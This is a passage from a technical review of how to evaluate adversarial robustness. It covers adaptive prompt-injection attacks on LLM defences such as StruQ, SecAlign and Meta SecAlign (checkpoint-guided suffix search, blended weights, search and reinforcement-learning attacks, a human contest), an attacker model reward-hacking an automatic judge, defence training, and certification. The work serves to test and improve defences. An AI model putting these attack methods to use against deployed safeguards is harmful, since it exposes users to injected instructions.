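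Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so a suffix that works on one usually needs only small changes to work on the next. Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on up to 100% of 50 tasks against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 6% against SecAlign on Llama 3, and giving it the same total number of steps barely helped. Using the checkpoints in the same way raised the success rate of BEAST, a gradient-free suffix search, from 0% to 80%. The improvement therefore comes from the intermediate checkpoints, and both the gradient-based and gradient-free searches had been missing suffixes that work.

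Real attackers don't usually have the saved copies. But they can make substitutes by blending the weights of the original and defended models in different proportions, if both sets of weights are public. Yang and colleagues used 51 blends and succeeded on 90% of 20 tasks. They also used a SecAlign model to find a single suffix that worked on 63.9% of prompts against the 8-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign, without using that model's weights. Suffixes found on Mistral and Qwen models did not transfer to Meta SecAlign at all.

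Most of these tests have the narrow goal of making the model print one word. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tried more varied instructions and found that even standard GCG scored above 0.80 out of 1 against StruQ and 0.72 against SecAlign on one benchmark. *Claudini*, the project in which coding agents design attacks, tested white-box suffix attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign. The best existing method reached 82% after tuning, and the agents' best methods reached 100%. The tasks differ from AgentDojo's, but white-box suffix attacks now do about as well against this defence as Nasr and colleagues' search did.

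### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues could compare search with the human contest on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. Search succeeded on 69% of them, and the contest participants collectively succeeded on all 29.

The collective figure counts a combination as broken if any participant broke it, and hundreds of people may have tried. If each submission had a 3% chance of success, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 100 independent submissions succeeded. The search ran once per combination, with no restarts. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two more combinations than the search, and the other two did worse than it. So the contest is good evidence that successful attacks existed where the search found none, but weak evidence that a typical expert beats a program.

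The success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who submitted attacks and how often they repeated a method that worked.

### Errors of automatic judges

An attacker that learns from a score can exploit flaws in how it is scored. During the attack on StruQ, the attacker model learned that repeating a word many times makes a language model likely to echo it. This earned a high score without showing that the model had followed an injected instruction. Nasr and colleagues call this reward hacking, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule it out.

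The risk that an attack fools the automatic scoring is greater for Circuit Breakers than for Meta SecAlign. The score that guided the attack on Circuit Breakers included the verdict of HarmBench's automatic judge, so the attack was rewarded for fooling that judge. AgentDojo mostly avoids this problem by checking whether the assistant took the forbidden action, such as sending an email, but the organisers of the human contest still found errors in the automatic check and had people rule on appeals.

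Simple word-matching can also inflate success rates. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 1,024 answers from a benchmark that counts an attack as successful if a certain word appears in the answer. This rule counted 67 failures as successes, in some cases because a word such as "cat" appeared inside "indicate". They added nine votes from three language models and required all nine to agree, which removed every error in that sample.

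### How even was the contest?

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence with the attack they thought most likely to beat it, on the benchmark its developers had chosen. They say the results can't be used to rank the defences. The results also can't be used to rank the attack families, because RPO was the only defence tested against both a gradient-based attack and another automated one.

Later work compares two gradient-free families, search and reinforcement learning, more closely, and the gap between them depends on the number of attempts allowed. *PISmith* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign on 13 benchmarks. TAP and PAIR, which search by rewriting prompts, succeeded 11% and 16% of the time when they had one final attempt. A new reinforcement-learning attack, also called PISmith, succeeded 87% of the time. Chen and colleagues later gave TAP 800 attempts against the same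 defence on the same base model, and it succeeded on 84.6% of tasks, compared with 95.1% for PISmith with ten attempts. The benchmarks differ, but much of the weakness of search in the earlier test seems to have come from having too few attempts.

The study's attackers had resources that critics could call unrealistic, but Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences work, not how many resources it takes to break them. They argue that a defence isn't secure if a day of computing on ordinary hardware can break it. The search attack doesn't need a large budget anyway, since Chen and colleagues released a version that uses cheaper models and costs less than $200 for all 80 AgentDojo tasks, even if every attempt fails.

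The choice of test cases can also exaggerate the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports such a gap for several defences on a small Qwen model, but the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered 40 that were already known to be vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues' comparison for Meta SecAlign doesn't have this problem, because both figures come from their own tests on AgentDojo.

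### The developers' answer

Chen and colleagues include developers of StruQ and Meta SecAlign, and Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the search attacks in the 12-defence study. They accept that adaptive attacks succeed more than 95% of the time against Meta SecAlign, and identify its training on weak, fixed injections as one of two causes. For every training example, their new method runs a PAIR-style search against the current model, tries 240 injections and trains on the best one. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs.

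The other cause is the training loss. Meta SecAlign's loss rewards the model for improving on the undefended model's response to the same injected input, which is a low standard. The new loss, SecPO, compares it with the undefended model's response when there is no injection:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{p(u\mid I)}{p_0(u\mid C)}-\log\frac{p(a\mid I)}{p_0(a\mid C)}\Big]\Big)$$

Here *p* is a probability under the model being trained, and *p*₀ is a probability under the undefended model. The input with the injection is *I*, and the input without it is *C*. The answer the user wants is *u*, and the answer the attacker wants is *a*. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Meta SecAlign's loss uses *I* in all four places.

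Suppose the undefended model gives the attacker's answer a probability of 0.9 on the injected input and 0.001 on the clean one, with the remaining probability going to the user's answer in each case. Partway through training, the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 on the injected input. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the number inside σ is +0.22 under the old loss and −0.69 under SecPO. Both losses push the model in the same direction on this example, but SecPO pushes about 1.5 times as hard because the model is further from meeting SecPO's standard.

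The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B. None of the three attacks was used in training.

| Training | Evolutionary search | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| with searched attacks | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| with searched attacks and the new loss | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

Chen and colleagues then trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the injections saved from the Llama run. A reproduction of the 12-defence study's search on AgentDojo succeeded on 81.3% of tasks without a defence, 78.8% with Meta SecAlign's training and 8.8% (7 of 80) with the new method. Because the sample is small, the true rate for the new method could be as high as 17%. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90. The model performed about as well on harmless tasks as before.

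This is the best evidence so far that training can protect a language model against adaptive search. It also complicates Nasr and colleagues' view that training must generate attacks against the current model, because the Qwen model learned from a fixed collection of attacks made for a different model. When the Qwen model was trained on the same collection with the old loss, evolutionary search still succeeded on 60.9% of tasks, so the loss seems to matter as much as the attacks.

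Training on embedding-space attacks had helped CAT resist jailbreaks, but in six trials with the old loss, it left the 8-billion-parameter model slightly more vulnerable to fixed injections than ordinary training did. In one trial, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 46.7% to 25.9%.

There is less evidence on attacks that differ more from the search used in training. TAP and the evolutionary search both use a language model to rewrite readable text, much as PAIR does. With the new method, GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B was 5.8%. But ordinary GCG also had a success rate of only 6% against SecAlign, which Checkpoint-GCG then largely broke. Chen and colleagues exclude attackers with access to the weights from their threat model, arguing that filters can easily catch the gibberish such attacks produce. They did not test the new models with Checkpoint-GCG or a human contest, but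 they have released the weights, so others can run those tests.

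## What evidence would support a claim of robustness to attacks in general?

No experiment can show that a defence resists attacks in general, because nobody can list every change an attacker might make. Developers can support narrower claims, for example that few adversarial examples exist within a stated perturbation set, or that a model also resists several kinds of change it wasn't trained on. Some papers make broader claims after comparing gradient-based attacks with gradient-free ones.

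### Reading results across the two families

Comparing gradient-based and gradient-free attacks is informative only if both search the same perturbation set. If the gradient-free attack can make larger or different changes, it may succeed because training did not cover those changes, in which case its success would not be evidence about the gradients.

| Result within one perturbation set | What follows |
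|---|---|
| The gradient-free attack breaks inputs that the gradient-based attack missed | The gradient-based attack was inadequate, because of masked gradients, poor settings or a bug |
| The gradient-based attack breaks more inputs | Little, since almost any model gives this result |
| Both attacks break a similar, small share of inputs | Either the model is robust or both attacks are weak |

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks input by input, because total success rates can hide inputs that a gradient-free attack breaks and a gradient-based attack misses. Suppose a gradient-based attack breaks 50 of 100 images and a gradient-free attack breaks 30. If all 30 are among the 50, nothing looks wrong. But if 20 of the 30 are outside the 50, at least 70 images are vulnerable, and the gradient-based attack missed 20 of them despite its higher success rate.

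Gradient-based attacks normally succeed more often than gradient-free ones because each gradient carries so much information. This pattern doesn't show robustness, since an undefended network can produce it too.

Similar scores against gradient-based and gradient-free attacks are just as ambiguous. Boytsov and colleagues' random ensembles kept about 91% accuracy against both, but as little as 18% against transferred adversarial examples. Randomness is a common reason gradient-free attacks fail. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that randomised defences generally resisted query-based attacks better than other defences, so a low success rate for Square Attack on a randomised model is weak evidence of robustness.

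Some papers rely on gradient-based attacks alone to rule out gradient masking. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a form of adversarial training, concluded that a model was free of gradient obfuscation because more attack steps and restarts barely lowered its accuracy. But more steps would also make no difference on a classifier with zero slope. The paper's AutoAttack results are more relevant because that suite includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

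### Auditing a claim of "genuine robustness"

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, defended a network that uses 2,381 numerical features to classify Windows programs as harmless or malicious. Their defence, which does not use adversarial training, runs the network ten times with random dropout and measures how much the outputs vary. If they vary a lot, it rounds the features more coarsely and consults a second classifier that looks at other properties of the file.

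They report that gradient-free and black-box attacks succeeded 18.7% to 31.5% of the time, compared with 31.2% to 37.2% for gradient-based attacks. They take this consistency as a sign of "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". Their results were as follows:

| Attack | Uses gradients? | Stated limit | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | yes | ε = 0.3 | 68.4% | 31.2% |
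| PGD, 20 steps | yes | ε = 0.1 | 71.6% | 35.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | yes | none | 72.6% | 37.2% |
| Auto-PGD | yes | none | 69.3% | 31.2% |
| PGD adapted to Windows files | yes | none | 74.8% | 35.0% |
| BPDA with EOT | yes | 50 queries | not reported | 31.5% |
| Square Attack | no | 5,000 queries | not reported | 24.3% |
| HopSkipJump | no | 3,000 queries | not reported | 18.7% |

The highest figure in the "gradient-free" range, 31.5%, comes from BPDA with EOT, which uses gradients. The two attacks that are actually gradient-free succeeded less often than every gradient-based attack. This is the usual pattern, and it doesn't prove robustness or rule out gradient masking.

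There are also reasons to expect both gradient-free attacks to do badly here. Dropout makes the defence's outputs random, and rounding flattens the scores that Square Attack relies on. Square Attack was designed for images and convolutional networks, whereas this network is not convolutional and takes a list of program features as input. Without results on the undefended network, we can't tell whether either attack works on this kind of data. The query limits are also low, and the paper reports no tests with higher ones.

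BPDA with EOT was the adaptive attack, since it approximates the gradient through the rounding and averages over the random dropout. It should have been the strongest attack, but the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack and both ordinary versions of PGD succeeded more often. The limit of 50 queries may be the reason, because BPDA with EOT could take only five steps if each of the ten random draws at each step counts as a query. An attacker who knows the defence can always use a standard attack instead, so an adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one needs more work.

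The limits on how much each attack could change an input also make the comparison hard to interpret. FGSM could make changes three times as large as PGD's, and the paper gives no limit for most of the other attacks. Auto-PGD only tied with one-step FGSM, which would suggest gradient masking if both had the same limit. A quarter or more of the attacks also failed on the undefended network, so either they were weak or the allowed changes were too small to fool it more often.

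Chaudhary and Doppalpudi themselves attribute the defence's performance against the Carlini–Wagner attack to "gradient disruption" caused by rounding, which describes gradient masking. They also argue that rounding makes the network insensitive to small changes. The coarsest setting rounds each feature to the nearest multiple of 16, and they say that changes smaller than 8 have no effect. That is true for a value of 32, which is in the middle of the range that rounds to 32, but a change of only 2, from 39 to 41, moves the rounded value from 32 to 48.

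The results don't support the claim of genuine robustness, although the defence roughly halved the success rate of five standard attacks and the system takes only 1.76 times as long to run. At least 37.2% of attempts can succeed, and the worst-case figure over all eight attacks, which the paper does not give, could be much higher. A better adaptive attack would search for changes that fool the network while keeping its outputs consistent across the ten runs, because the defence then rounds less and does not use the second classifier.

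### A protocol for testing

The following protocol draws mainly on the 2019 guidelines from Carlini and colleagues.

1. Fix the perturbation set and the attacker's knowledge before testing. The malware results show how hard it is to compare attacks that had different limits.
2. Run gradient-based and gradient-free attacks within that set, including at least one that sees only labels. Check first that each attack works on an undefended version of the model. *Evaluating the Evaluators* lists unverified attack code and uneven computing budgets among the causes of false security.
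3. Increase each attack's budget until the result stops changing. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps as a simple test. They note that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but that black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.
4. Count an input as broken if any attack breaks it.
5. Keep whole types of attack out of training and use them only for testing. Carlini and colleagues suggest rotations and shifts, everyday image damage, and random noise. An evaluator can try rotations and shifts exhaustively, so masked gradients can't hide a weakness to them.
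6. Build an attack for this particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues say that a convincing claim of improved robustness needs a strong adaptive evaluation. One way to start is to remove the defence's components one at a time and see which of them is stopping the existing attacks.
7. Train the model with several random seeds and report every result. A single run can be lucky, and with TRADES, one seed gave twice the robust accuracy of another.
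8. Release the trained model and the code. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they tested in 2018 as they spent attacking them.

The last step matters because few researchers check other people's defences. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one re-evaluated earlier ones. They also warn against following their checklist mechanically, because completely ineffective defences could probably pass every item, while some of the strongest defences, including Mądry and colleagues', do not.

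Newer work by Scionis and colleagues helps with the protocol's third step by tracking how an attack suite's optimality rises with its budget. On one ImageNet model under ℓ2 changes, AutoAttack's optimality was 93.7%, while their own suite reached 96.7% with 4,000 passes per image and 98.4% with 12,000. But a suite can score 100% and still miss adversarial examples if every attack in their gradient-based pool misses them too.

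*Auto-ART* describes software that automates much of the testing. Its results illustrate why a test should cover several distance measures and report the worst result. Across ten CIFAR-10 models, accuracy was 12.3 points lower when averaged over ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and other kinds of change than under ℓ∞ changes alone, and 23.5 points lower under the worst kind. The average and the worst case therefore differ by 11.2 points, although the paper's abstract gives the gap as 23.5.

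Auto-ART's automatic check for gradient masking is less convincing. It combines the size of the gradient, the gap between white-box and black-box results, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise. The paper reports that the check caught 92% of 12 configurations known to mask gradients, but its developer had chosen the threshold for gradient size to reach that rate on the same 12. The check treats a large gradient as a warning, so a defence with no gradient gets a perfect score on that measure. The same measure flagged Wong and colleagues' fast CIFAR-10 model, even though Croce and Hein had found that gradient-based attacks were much stronger against it than Square Attack.

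### What a formal guarantee adds

Accuracy under attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. A verifier can give a lower bound. It is a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example exists around a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier proves to have no adversarial example around them. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains that the true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

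A small example shows how a proof can cover inputs that no attack has tried. Suppose a network takes one number *x* and computes the score

$$0.15-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-x)$$

Suppose a model gives an input *x* the score 0.15 − ReLU(*x* − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − *x*), and its answer is correct if the score is positive. The original input is 0.5, and the attacker may shift it by up to 0.1 in either direction. Each ReLU term can be as large as 0.1, so bounding the terms separately shows only that the score is at least 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, which is too low to prove robustness. But the two terms can't both be positive for the same *x*. If the verifier considers inputs below 0.5 and inputs above 0.5 separately, one term is always zero, and the score is at least 0.05. Every allowed input therefore gets the correct answer, so no attack within this range can succeed, with or without gradients.

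Splitting the problem into cases like this is called branch and bound. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines it with a more refined way of calculating bounds. The method is exact if it runs for long enough, but each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so the worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size.

The two bounds almost meet for one MNIST model, which its developers trained specifically to make such proofs possible. For ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, its accuracy was 93.96% under AutoAttack, and its proven accuracy is 93.32%. In a test set of 10,000 images, 9,332 are proven robust, 604 are misclassified either unaltered or under attack, and 64 are undecided. A new attack within this limit could break at most those 64. The model also had the highest accuracy under attack of the nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, so training for proofs had not made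 it weaker in practice.

A low certified accuracy doesn't show that a model is vulnerable, because the verifier may be too weak to prove that the model is robust. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) introduces a verifier for ℓ2 changes. On the same two CIFAR-10 networks, it certified more than three times as many images as two leading alternatives, and the increase came entirely from better proofs.

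### How far certification reaches

Exact robust accuracy can now be proved for some colour-image classifiers, but only for small networks and small changes. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tested a CIFAR-10 network on 200 images with ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255. Two verifiers each certified 39.5% of the images, and PGD also left 39.5% accuracy, so robust accuracy on those images is exactly 39.5%. But the network classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model classifies 87.1% correctly and keeps 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with changes up to four times as large, though the 44.0% is unproven.

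The faster of the two verifiers averaged about 120 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and the slower about 305. At those rates, one machine would need two to five weeks for the full test set of 10,000 images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes exact verification as a major bottleneck, since better training for certification has little practical use if nobody can complete the proofs. One of its benchmarks uses CNN-7 networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and includes cases that a leading verifier could not settle within its time limit. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also uses seven-layer networks, with radii of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 1/255 on TinyImageNet.

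Randomised smoothing avoids the limit on network size. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, takes a majority vote over the model's answers, and uses the size of the majority to calculate how far an attacker would have to move the input to change the result. Auto-ART includes it for networks of any size, but offers exact verification only for those with fewer than a million parameters. The smoothing guarantee applies to the voting system, not the original model. It covers ℓ2 changes and holds with high probability, such as 99.9%, because it depends on a finite number of random samples.

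Certified results also vary between training runs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) trained ten small networks on each of two datasets, changing only the random seed and stopping when test accuracy reached a fixed level. Certified robustness on 100 test images still differed greatly from network to network. A guarantee for one trained model therefore doesn't apply to a retrained copy.

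Even a correct proof covers only the inputs and changes that the verifier checked. Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs for a set of test images do not extend to any other image, including the new ones a deployed model has to classify. The MNIST proof does not cover an attacker who rotates a digit or turns a few black pixels white. The verifier may also contain errors. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark called SoundnessBench that exposed bugs in three established verifiers, so strong attacks are worth running even on certified inputs. An attack that succeeds within the certified set reveals a mistake in the verifier or in the attack code.
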